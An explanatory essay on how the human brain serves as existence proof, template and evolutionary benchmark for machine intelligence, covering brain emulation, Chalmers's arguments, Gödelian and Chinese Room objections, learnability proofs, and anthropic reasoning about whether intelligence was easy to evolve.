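# The Human Brain as Evidence and Template for Machine Intelligence, and the Cost of Simulating Its Evolution

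## How the brain serves as evidence about machine intelligence

The human brain is the clearest known case of a physical system with general intelligence, the ability to cope with almost any kind of problem. Researchers have used it in three ways to study whether machines could match it, how hard that would be and when it might happen. Its existence is proof that some arrangement of matter can be intelligent. Its structure is a template that engineers might copy or learn from. And because it evolved through a long process of variation and selection, researchers can try to estimate how much computation it would take to simulate that process. All three arguments rest on basic facts about nerve cells and how people measure computation.

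### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a nerve cell with branches that receive signals and, usually, one long fibre, the axon, that carries the cell's own signal away. There is a small voltage between the inside and outside of the cell, and incoming signals raise or lower it. In a typical neuron, little happens at the far end of the axon until the voltage crosses a threshold. The voltage then rises sharply and falls back within a millisecond or two, and this pulse, called a spike, travels along the axon. Spikes are all-or-none, so a stronger input produces more of them rather than bigger ones.

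A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. At most synapses, an arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron either more or less likely to spike. Some synapses have a large effect and others hardly any, and these strengths change with use. In one well-known pattern, a synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron repeatedly spikes just before the receiving one, and weaker when the order reverses. Neuroscientists think much of learning consists of such changes, together with the growth of new connections and the loss of old ones. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. It shows which cells connect, but not how each cell responds to signals.

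Real nervous systems depart from this outline. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025), a survey of attempts to model whole brains, reports that only a few neurons seem to spike in the roundworm *C. elegans*, a standard laboratory animal about a millimetre long. Many of the others pass on smoothly varying voltages. Yet the worm learns to prefer an odour it has met together with food.

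The worm does so with about 300 neurons. The survey's web summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, puts the adult fruit fly at about 140,000 neurons, the mouse at about 70 million and the human at about 86 billion. Each of these animals has roughly 500 to 1,200 times as many neurons as the one before. The number of synapses grows even faster, from around 6,200 in the worm (some 20 per neuron) to around 50 million in the fly (some 360 per neuron). But neuron count alone does not determine intelligence. An elephant has an estimated 257 billion neurons, three times the human number, so how the cells connect and what they do must matter as well.

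### Counting computation

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as adding 2.5 to 3.1. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s measures a machine's speed as the number of these operations it does each second.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) uses a figure of about 1,000 FLOP/s for running an extremely simple model of a neuron. At that rate, simulating a worm's 300 neurons in real time takes 300,000 FLOP/s, and simulating a day, or 86,400 seconds, takes about 26 billion FLOP. A computer running at a billion FLOP/s would finish that simulated day in 26 seconds, while one running at 10,000 FLOP/s would take a month to do the same amount of computation.

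Mixing up the two units causes confusion in this subject because a brain's activity is naturally a rate, while the training compute of an AI model (all the FLOP used to train it) is a total. Shulman and Bostrom state the compute needed to rerun evolution as a speed that a computer would have to sustain for one year. Multiplying their figure by the 31.5 million seconds in a year gives a total, which is seven and a half orders of magnitude larger. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1,000 is three orders of magnitude above 1, and the human brain has between eight and nine orders of magnitude more neurons than the worm. Many estimates in this field are so rough that getting the order of magnitude right, or coming within several of it, counts as good enough.

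### Proof, template and product of a search

As an existence proof, the brain supports the claim that machine intelligence is possible. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976), noting that birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers later put the argument in a stricter form in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), with premises that a critic can deny one by one. Because the argument doesn't require understanding the brain, it doesn't show how to build an intelligent machine or when one will be built.

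The brain can be treated as the product of a search. If blind variation and selection produced human intelligence, the same kind of search should produce it again, given enough computing power, and the size of the original search gives a first estimate of how much is enough. This holds only if intelligence did not evolve on Earth through extraordinary luck, which is much harder to check than it looks.

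Methods that use the brain as a template differ in how closely they copy it. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay and not his later book of the same name, described a spectrum from "completely unnatural techniques" to whole brain emulation. In emulation, the closest form of imitation, researchers would scan a particular brain, reconstruct its neurons and synapses, and run the result on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) pointed out that this might require surprisingly little insight. Researchers would need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, but not a theory of how the parts together produce intelligence.

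Brain-inspired AI borrows a principle or structure from the brain without reproducing any particular brain. This requires more understanding than copying a brain would, because somebody must first decide which features are worth borrowing. The standard example is the artificial neural network, which consists of highly simplified units joined by adjustable numbers that play the role of synaptic strengths. Other AI owes little to the brain, such as a program that reasons by hand-written rules. Language models fall between such programs and a copied brain, since they run on artificial neural networks but nobody scans a brain to build one.

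Bostrom thought the biological approaches were more certain to succeed eventually, since engineers could take apart a system already known to work, but that an unnatural or hybrid approach might well get there sooner. In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online discussion of his later book, KatjaGrace (2014) compared emulation to picking the lock of a store to steal a finished technology, where years of progress yield nothing until the door opens. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that copying a brain in detail and drawing useful principles from it lie on a continuum, and that partial knowledge of the brain would probably feed into other kinds of AI before a complete copy became affordable. If he is right, emulation research could hasten machine intelligence even if it never produces an emulation.

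### Simulation and emulation

Copying a brain closely can mean simulating it or emulating it. A simulation matches the brain's outputs but may not reproduce their internal causes, while an emulation matches them by reproducing those causes at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computing, where an emulator lets a new machine run an old machine's software. The emulator reproduces the contents of the old machine's memory and the steps of its processor, but not the underlying electronics.

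They also defined simulation and emulation formally. Let *x(t)* be the state of the brain at time *t*. A rule *f* determines the next state from the inputs *I* and the current state, *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and a second rule *g* determines the output from the current state, *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A model has its own states and rules, *F* and *G*. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It also emulates the brain if *F* is the same rule as *f*, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

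The definition is too demanding if read strictly. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until the outputs no longer agree, and even three connected neurons can behave chaotically. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggested requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own random noise. Such a copy would do something the original might have done, though not exactly what the original goes on to do.

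Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns statistical patterns in the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event, misremember it as the writer would, or report having no memory of it. The diary contains far too little information to determine which of many possible brains produced it. Good performance on familiar material therefore cannot show whether a system is an emulation or an imitation, so it has to be tested on situations that the training material did not cover.

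The survey sets a minimum standard for calling a model a candidate emulation. The model must cover nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, distinguish types of cell and work at the time scale of spikes. Its neurons may be as simple as point neurons, which treat each cell as a single unit without spatial structure. "Nearly all" means at least 90 per cent of neurons in the full survey, and 95 per cent of neurons across 95 per cent of the brain's volume in the web summary. A model can meet this standard without being accurate, since accuracy is measured separately by how well the model predicts what the living brain does.

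### Evolution as a search method

Programmers can also imitate evolution, the process that made the brain, rather than the brain itself. An evolutionary algorithm is a search method that varies candidate designs, scores them with a procedure called a fitness function, and builds the next round from the best.

Suppose a programmer wants a simulated beetle that can get out of a maze. Ten numbers determine how the beetle moves in response to what it senses. She starts with 100 beetles whose numbers are random, lets each take 1,000 steps, and scores it by how near it comes to the exit. Then she keeps the ten best, makes ten copies of each with small random changes, and tests the copies in the same way. Most beetles in the first round walk into walls, but after a few hundred rounds, if the maze is not too hard, some will reach the exit even though nobody programmed a route.

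Varying a beetle means adding a small random amount to each of its ten numbers, which takes ten FLOP, not counting the work of drawing the random numbers. Scoring it means working out 1,000 movements. If each movement takes ten multiplications and ten additions, scoring takes 20,000 FLOP, two thousand times as much as varying. Over 500 rounds, the whole search uses about a billion FLOP, of which variation accounts for only half a million.

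The imbalance grows as the candidates become more capable, because a creature that learns has to do its learning before it can be meaningfully scored. Shulman and Bostrom note that the fitness function typically takes more computation than any other part of an evolutionary algorithm, and that a search for artificial intelligence would plausibly have to simulate brain development, learning and cognition to score each candidate. They therefore base their estimate on the number of neurons in living animals rather than the number of animals. A bacterium and a monkey are each one trial of evolution, but the monkey takes vastly more computation to simulate. In nature, living and reproducing serves as the fitness function, and no computer is needed. An engineer has to supply the computation for every test, though she could reduce it if she found a simpler test that still picked out the right candidates.

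### How the arguments developed

Moravec's essay of May 1976 made the evolutionary argument and compared computers with nervous systems. He estimated that the computers of his day were a factor of one million less powerful than intelligent nervous systems, blamed that gap for the disappointing progress of AI, and thought that a decade could close it. A reply followed within weeks, most likely from the AI pioneer John McCarthy, whose initials mark the file. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) argued that the ideas then current might not suffice even with a billion times the processing power, and suggested that existing computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether AI lacks hardware or ideas. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) later predicted cheap machines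 with enough power in the 2020s.

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap, which grew out of a workshop in Oxford the year before, turned emulation from a science fiction theme into a list of technical requirements. Two years later, Chalmers presented the emulation and evolutionary arguments together. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and held, much as the reply to Moravec had, that software was the main bottleneck. In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom objected that the evolutionary argument faces an observation selection effect, since beings who ask how they evolved will always find that evolution succeeded on their planet, however rare such success may be. They also calculated that simply rerunning evolution would remain out of reach even after another century of computing progress at the historical pace. The second chapter of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*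 (2014) considered AI and whole brain emulation alongside routes that run through biological brains and human organisations. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, summarises the chapter as saying that emulation is likely to succeed after enough incremental progress in existing technologies, while the path to AI is less clear and may involve sudden jumps.

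## What the existence of the human brain shows

### Two arguments for human-level AI

Chalmers set out two arguments for human-level AI, by which he meant AI at least as intelligent as an average human. One relies on copying the brain:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

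A machine, in his sense, is a complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Every other organ of the body appears to be one, and he saw no reason to exempt the brain. He supported the second premise by arguing that a computer could in principle simulate the physics of any machine as closely as anyone liked, and that people keep getting better at simulating biological systems. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because an emulation roughly reproduces the brain's patterns of behaviour and he chose to measure intelligence by behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent beings from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a decision to halt the research.

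His other argument starts from the brain's origin:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long.
3. Therefore, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people, who have both, should be able to get the same result much faster. Chalmers noted that one could resist this argument by claiming that evolution had supernatural or other nonmechanical help, had enormous luck, or needed a history too complex to duplicate. To clarify the dispute, he added to both premises that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously". Anyone who believes in divine help or extraordinary luck must now reject the first premise. But the added wording does not answer the objection about a complex history, since a process can be entirely mechanical and still be too complex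 to repeat. Evidence from Earth also cannot easily settle the objection about luck, because of the observation selection effect that Shulman and Bostrom pointed out.

Both arguments support machine intelligence only up to the human level. Chalmers noted that beyond a certain point, emulating brains better does not make them more intelligent, so going further would require another method. He thought it implausible that humans are at the upper limit of intelligence, but the existence of human brains is no evidence either way.

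### What birds proved about flight

Moravec makes the same kind of argument more simply with a comparison to flight. Even before 1903, sparrows showed that heavier-than-air flight was physically possible, because air could hold up a body much denser than itself. They did not show inventors which features of a bird mattered. Many inventors built machines with flapping wings, but the design that worked had fixed wings and a separate propeller.

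The existence of the human brain does not show when people might build machine intelligence, just as the existence of birds did not show when people would fly. Leonardo da Vinci was sketching flying machines by about 1500, four centuries before the Wright brothers took off. Birds were equally good proof that flight was possible in both periods, but engines and the understanding of wings had improved by the Wright brothers' time.

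The comparison with flight is weaker in two respects. Insects, birds and bats evolved flight separately, which gave inventors several designs and good reason to think that others would work, whereas human-level intelligence is known from a single species. People also agree about what flying is and that aeroplanes do it, but they disagree about whether a machine that behaves intelligently is really intelligent or only imitates intelligence.

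### Four conclusions and what each one needs

People often treat the human brain's existence as evidence for four different conclusions at once: that machine intelligence is possible in principle, that it is possible on hardware people could build, that a feasible search could find it, and that it is likely to arrive soon.

Machine intelligence is possible in principle if the brain is a machine, because an artificial system with the same kinds of parts in the same arrangement would do what a brain does. The builder could even grow those parts from living cells, so this argument does not depend on whether a digital computer could do the same.

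The brain's existence does not by itself show that general intelligence is possible on hardware we could build. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, which proves that general intelligence can be compact and energy-efficient when it is made of living tissue. Drawing the same conclusion for computers requires assuming that a computation can reproduce what the brain does, and that it can do so without tracking too much detail. Computers can in principle simulate physics as closely as anyone likes, but a simulation that followed every molecule in a brain would need far more computing power than anybody could supply. How much detail a model can safely leave out is an empirical question, and estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain vary widely because researchers answer it differently.

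A third premise is that some feasible procedure leads to the right program, since even a fast enough computer is useless without it. For example, a safe's 30-digit combination exists and anyone could dial it, but finding it at a billion tries a second would take, on average, more than a thousand times the age of the universe. For emulation, the procedure would be scanning a brain. For the evolutionary argument, it would be an artificial search that needs much less computation than the natural one, or a repeat of the natural search on a large enough computer.

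Concluding that machine intelligence is likely soon requires all of this, plus some idea of how fast scanning, computing and understanding will improve and how likely a disaster or a ban is to interrupt them.

### Whether a computer can do what a brain does

The best-known attempt to prove that it cannot comes from mathematical logic. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. For a given set of rules F, he constructed a statement G that amounts to "the rules F do not prove this statement". If F proved G, F would contradict itself. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

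The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates people from machines. A computer that proves theorems follows some set of rules F and cannot prove the corresponding G, while a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. Since this applies to any computer, Lucas concluded that no computer is equal to the human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later defended a version of the argument. *Learning in brain and machine*, a paper on models of the mind, draws the narrower conclusion that the mind is not a formal logical system, and criticizes AI researchers for spending decades trying to model it as one.

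The weak point in Lucas's argument is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. She can use Gödel's reasoning to show that G is true *if* F is consistent, but a computer following F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, she must know that F is consistent. If F were a complete description of how her own brain produces mathematical beliefs, it would be far too complicated for her to check, and it might not be consistent, since people make mistakes and contradict themselves. Lucas has therefore not identified anything that a person can do and a computer can't.

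Chalmers made a different reply, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers, because his argument does not require the artificial system to be a conventional computer. Penrose thinks the brain is a mechanical system that relies on quantum processes no algorithm can capture. If so, engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. His view therefore counts against machine intelligence on ordinary computers, but not against machine intelligence in principle. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied that the brain works by following rules for manipulating symbols. His objection is similarly limited, because it applies to programs built from hand-written rules and artificial neural networks can avoid it.

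A more recent paper, *A third transition in science?*, argues that organisms keep finding new uses for the things around them in ways that mathematics based on set theory cannot capture. It infers that organisms are not universal Turing machines (idealised computers able to run any program) and that general AI is therefore impossible. The paper holds that the claim cannot be proved formally, since a proof would have to use the same mathematics it considers inadequate. Even if the paper is right about organisms, it would still need to explain why no artificial system could find new uses for things in the same way.

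Other critics doubt that the brain computes anything, which is different from claiming that computers can't reproduce what it does. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a post on a philosophy blog, expresses scepticism that any general theory of computation will apply to the brain, but sees no reason to deny that people can build computer models of neural systems that carry out precise calculations. Computers model the weather although the weather is not a computer. The emulation argument likewise requires only that computers can model the brain, whether or not the brain itself computes.

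The remaining way to deny the first premise is to hold that the mind is partly nonphysical and influences the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he found little evidence for one this strong. He also suspected that even if consciousness does influence behaviour, people could emulate that influence. He did not consider the matter settled, and of the objections he discussed, only this one could, if correct, make human-level AI impossible on any hardware.

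### Performance and understanding

The philosopher John Searle accepted that the brain is a machine and asked whether running the right program is enough for understanding. In his 1980 thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match these symbols with others and passes back answers that a native speaker would find sensible, without understanding any of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, since it too only manipulates symbols according to rules.

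Searle also considered a program that copies the brain in detail. In his example, a man operates water pipes and valves in which each connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The system produces the right answers, but Searle thought neither the man nor the pipes understood Chinese. If he was right, a whole brain emulation would not understand anything either.

This is an objection to the third premise, that an emulation would be AI, and its strength depends on what "AI" means. Chalmers answered by defining intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, wholly by what a system does. Searle's man does give good answers, and a machine that answered questions in physics or military strategy equally well would have much the same effect on the world whether or not it understood them. The definition does not refute Searle, but it limits the argument's conclusion to performance,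 so people who care whether machines have minds need a further argument.

Chalmers holds elsewhere that a system that copies both the brain's outputs and its internal computational structure would also have the consciousness and understanding that go with them. This distinguishes emulations, which copy both, from simulations that copy only the outputs. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation and looks up the next line. It would match a person's outputs without anything like a person's thinking inside it, so one can agree with Block that it has no mind and still believe that an emulation does.

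*Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, an Alignment Forum wiki entry, suggests that the argument's most debated premise is that either an emulation could be conscious or intelligence does not depend on consciousness. If performance is what counts, an unconscious emulation is enough, unless consciousness changes what the brain does in a way no emulation could copy. This exception is the strong dualism that Chalmers left open.

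### Whether learning from data is practicable

An intelligent program could exist without anyone being able to find it. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that finding one by machine learning is infeasible. They accept, for the sake of argument, that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm behaves as humans do. They dispute the belief that engineers are bound to find such an algorithm soon.

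In one thought experiment, an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviours that people might display in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. She must find a program that behaves in a human-like way and fits in her computer's memory.

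The standard for success is very low. Let *n* be the length of the description of a situation *s*, *B* the set of all possible behaviours and *Bₛ* the behaviours that people might display in *s*. A program choosing at random picks a human-like behaviour with probability |*Bₛ*|/|*B*|. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and people might display ten of them, that is 1 per cent. Dr. Ingenia's program *A* has to beat this by a small margin ε(*n*):

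Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *Bₛ*] ≥ |*Bₛ*|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. Her method does not have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of doing so meets a similar condition.

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that this task is intractable, meaning that the time it takes grows faster than any fixed power of *n*. For *n* = 100, a method that takes *n*² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. Like most results of this kind, theirs assumes that a large family of notoriously hard problems has no fast solution, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

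The proof turns a problem already known to be intractable, called Perfect-vs-Chance, into Dr. Ingenia's problem. Each example in Perfect-vs-Chance consists of a string of *n* binary digits and a single-digit label. We are guaranteed that either some efficient program below a certain size predicts every label correctly, or no program below that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to tell from the examples which is true. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable.

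Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. One could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and test the program it produced on fresh examples. One would repeat this several times and keep the best program. If that program beat chance by a clear margin, a perfect program must exist, and if it didn't, there is almost certainly none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method can exist. They infer that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that rigorous tests will show that systems which seem human-like are not.

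Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the argument. D is the distribution of human behaviour when Dr. Ingenia's task is first described, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method that learns human behaviour quickly might fail on the strings and labels of Perfect-vs-Chance. It then could not solve that problem, and no contradiction would follow. The proof establishes that no fast method can learn *every* efficiently sampled distribution, and computer scientists had known something like that since the 1980s.

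Guerzhoy showed how much this matters by replacing human behaviour with image recognition in the proof. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that no computer can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, although computers have done so since 2012. It would even imply that a computer cannot learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

Human behaviour follows patterns. People playing chess, for example, almost always make legal moves. A learning method can use such patterns if it has suitable inductive biases, which are built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional neural networks, whose structure suits them to natural images. He says nobody has proved that a suitable bias for human behaviour as a whole can't be found, but he does not claim that one exists or that anyone will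 find it.

The proof fails as it stands. One possible repair relies on the fact that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones designed to be unpredictable, such as encrypting a message with a secret key. No learner could predict the encrypted text without the key. Guerzhoy replies that a learner's failure to do so is not interesting, and that people who perform long calculations usually write down the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier if the data included them. Whether learning human behaviour is tractable is still an open question, and answering it would require a mathematical description of human behaviour that nobody has.

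Even if the proof were repaired, it would apply to fewer cases than the paper suggests. Dr. Ingenia must reproduce what people do, but a machine could be as capable as a person without behaving like one, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. She also works only from examples of behaviour, whereas someone emulating a brain would start from a scan, which contains a different kind of information.

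The human brain's existence is some evidence against the claim that no feasible process could produce a human-like learner. Every child learns to behave like a human from a limited amount of experience, so the task is feasible for a learner with the right starting point. But engineers don't have that starting point, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find it. The brain's existence therefore doesn't show that engineers could carry out such a process themselves. That depends on how large evolution's search was and how much of it they could skip.

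### Why the argument gives no date

People who agreed that machines could match the brain have disagreed by centuries about when they would. Chalmers collected some of their forecasts. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good expected a machine far beyond human intelligence by 2000, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers's own argument allowed centuries, and he wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. The forecasters all had the brain as an example, but they differed over computing trends, the pace of neuroscience and the difficulty of finding the right algorithms.

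The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that forecasters of this kind tend to overestimate growth. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he criticises Chalmers and Bostrom for claiming that AI would quickly become vastly more intelligent than humans. He grants for the sake of argument that AI could come close to human intelligence, so most of his criticism does not affect the existence argument. But one of his points also applies to how long reaching the human level might take. Good ideas tend to become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. In the 1950s, each billion dollars of pharmaceutical research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved in the United States, compared with fewer than one by the 2000s. If brain science follows the same pattern, brain simulation could keep improving, in line with the second premise of the emulation argument, but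 reaching the human level could still take much longer than past progress would suggest.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) replied to Chalmers that human life might end long before such machines arrive. Chalmers's conclusion allows for this, since it holds only in the absence of disasters. But anyone who forecasts that human-level AI is likely by a given year has to account for the chance that something prevents it.

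Bostrom accepted this limit in his 2014 book. He thought that having the brain as a template strongly supports the view that machine intelligence is eventually feasible, and that it becomes more likely the further ahead one looks. But he did not think anyone could use the template to work out when to expect it, because the rate of future discoveries in brain science is so hard to predict.

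## Whether evolution's success shows that intelligence is easy to produce

Chalmers's evolutionary argument treats evolution's success as a sign that intelligence can't be extraordinarily difficult to produce. Similar reasoning applies to sonar. Bats and dolphins evolved it, so it is probably something that a few billion years of variation and selection will produce. In his talk *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman accepted this reasoning for sonar but called it suspect for intelligence. If sonar were very hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, but beings who wonder about intelligence will live on a planet where it evolved, however hard it is to evolve.

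### Two versions of the evolutionary argument

Shulman and Bostrom distinguished two versions of the argument from evolution to AI. Both infer from the existence of human intelligence that it was not hard for evolution to produce. "Not hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and that most planets with life eventually produce such brains. In the hard case, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so evolution needs extraordinary luck. In their example of this case, only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces such brains.

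The argument from problem difficulty then continues:

1. If human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce.
2. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably produce it before long.
3. Therefore, engineers will probably produce human-level AI before long.

This version lets engineers use any method and assumes that they are at least roughly as good at the problem as blind selection. Chalmers relied on human foresight to support this assumption. In his talk, Shulman also cited fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which people have mastered and evolution never did. But Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument. Someone with enough of that confidence would not need the argument, because they would expect engineers to solve even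 problems that evolution had failed to solve.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on computing power rather than ingenuity. According to this argument, computers will soon be able to run a search as powerful as the one that produced us, and engineers could then get similar results by running it. The argument therefore depends on how much compute it would take to rerun evolution. Shulman and Bostrom found that this amount is far out of reach unless it can be greatly reduced.

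If intelligence was hard to evolve, neither version of the argument works. If the odds were one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a perfect rerun of Earth's history would almost certainly produce no intelligent species, and engineers would need about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ reruns to expect one success. The argument from problem difficulty would lose its support because evolution's success would no longer be a reason to expect engineers to succeed, though they still might, as they did with fission.

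### Why our existence may tell us little

Every civilisation that studies its own evolution will find that evolution produced intelligence, even if this happens on only one life-bearing planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Evolution's success on Earth therefore does not by itself show that intelligence is easy to produce. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners cannot learn the odds of winning from the fact that they all won.

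At such odds, the observable universe, with only about 10²⁴ stars, would almost certainly contain no intelligent life. But some cosmological theories describe a universe that is infinite, or so large that even the least likely events happen somewhere. In such a universe, our existence would be unsurprising however hard intelligence was to evolve.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such situations, and Shulman and Bostrom considered two rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we had been drawn at random from all the observers in our reference class, a group such as "humans" or "evolved intelligent beings". Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), we should also treat our own existence as favouring hypotheses on which more observers exist.

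They compared the rules using a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, you can't see anyone else, and you then learn that your room is one of the first ten. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

Under SSA, heads and tails are equally likely before you learn your room number, because the coin is fair and you would exist either way. If the coin landed heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but if it landed tails, only 10 people in 1,000 are. You are therefore 100 times as likely to find yourself in one of those rooms under heads, so learning that you are in one raises the probability of heads to 100/101, about 99 per cent.

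Under SIA, you start out favouring tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Finding yourself in a low-numbered room then favours heads by 100 to 1. The two effects cancel, so heads and tails are equally likely.

| Rule | Probability of heads before you learn your room | Probability of heads after you learn it is one of the first ten |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
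| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Shulman's talk gave a more familiar case that makes SIA seem reasonable. A radio show tosses a coin, then phones one randomly chosen number from the directory if it lands heads and 100 if it lands tails. Someone who gets a call should think tails much more likely than heads. Under SIA, existing is like getting a call. A critic can reply that people in a directory exist whether or not the phone rings, while there is no list of possible people waiting to be created.

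### What the two rules say about intelligence

Every evolved civilisation finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this was easy or hard. If we apply SSA with these civilisations as the reference class, our own discovery therefore does not change the odds that it was easy. We can still learn from traits that our existence did not require. If we thought it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1 per cent of planets like ours or on all of them, finding it on Earth would favour the second hypothesis by 100 to 1.

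SIA, by contrast, strongly favours easy intelligence. If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many planets with observers like us as in Shulman and Bostrom's hard case, so SIA multiplies the odds in favour of easy intelligence by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Other evidence hardly matters, because even if biologists had found that hard intelligence was a trillion trillion times more probable, SIA would still favour easy intelligence by 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1.

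SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves quickly everywhere. We live on a planet where it took about 4.5 billion years, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence evolved quickly and often, other civilisations might have settled the Earth before humans appeared, and fewer observers would see what we see. SIA therefore favours explanations for the absence of visible aliens that are compatible with many civilisations like ours, such as interstellar travel being practically impossible. SIA also raises the probability that we live in a computer simulation, because simulated people could greatly outnumber everyone else. Shulman and Bostrom argued that, given these complications, intelligence could be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but nowhere near as rare as one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

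The drawback of SIA is that it produces near-certainty from almost no evidence. Under SIA, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to the universe containing infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it does, without any astronomical evidence. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a theory on which every planet has an immense number of copies on "other planes". SIA would make this absurd-sounding theory hard to reject because the theory predicts so many observers. People willing to accept such results can treat the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve as practically certain, while everyone else has to look at what happened on Earth.

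### Clever animals outside our own ancestry

The selection effect does not remove the evidence from convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait. Every civilisation must descend from a lineage that became intelligent, but its planet need not have clever animals from other lineages.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nonetheless evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, along with good memories, visual communication and tool use. Corvids, the bird family that includes crows and ravens, split from our lineage about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose last common ancestor with us lived about 100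 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

Shulman and Bostrom concluded that learning, memory and tool use were probably not very hard to evolve once simple nervous systems existed. This rules out some of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve, so it should make us more confident that it wasn't, but several others remain possible.

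Clever animals may think in ways that evolution could not extend to human-level intelligence. A chess program can beat any human at chess, but its methods are of little use for anything else. If the brains of octopuses and crows are similarly limited, their evolution shows little about how hard it is to evolve a brain like ours.

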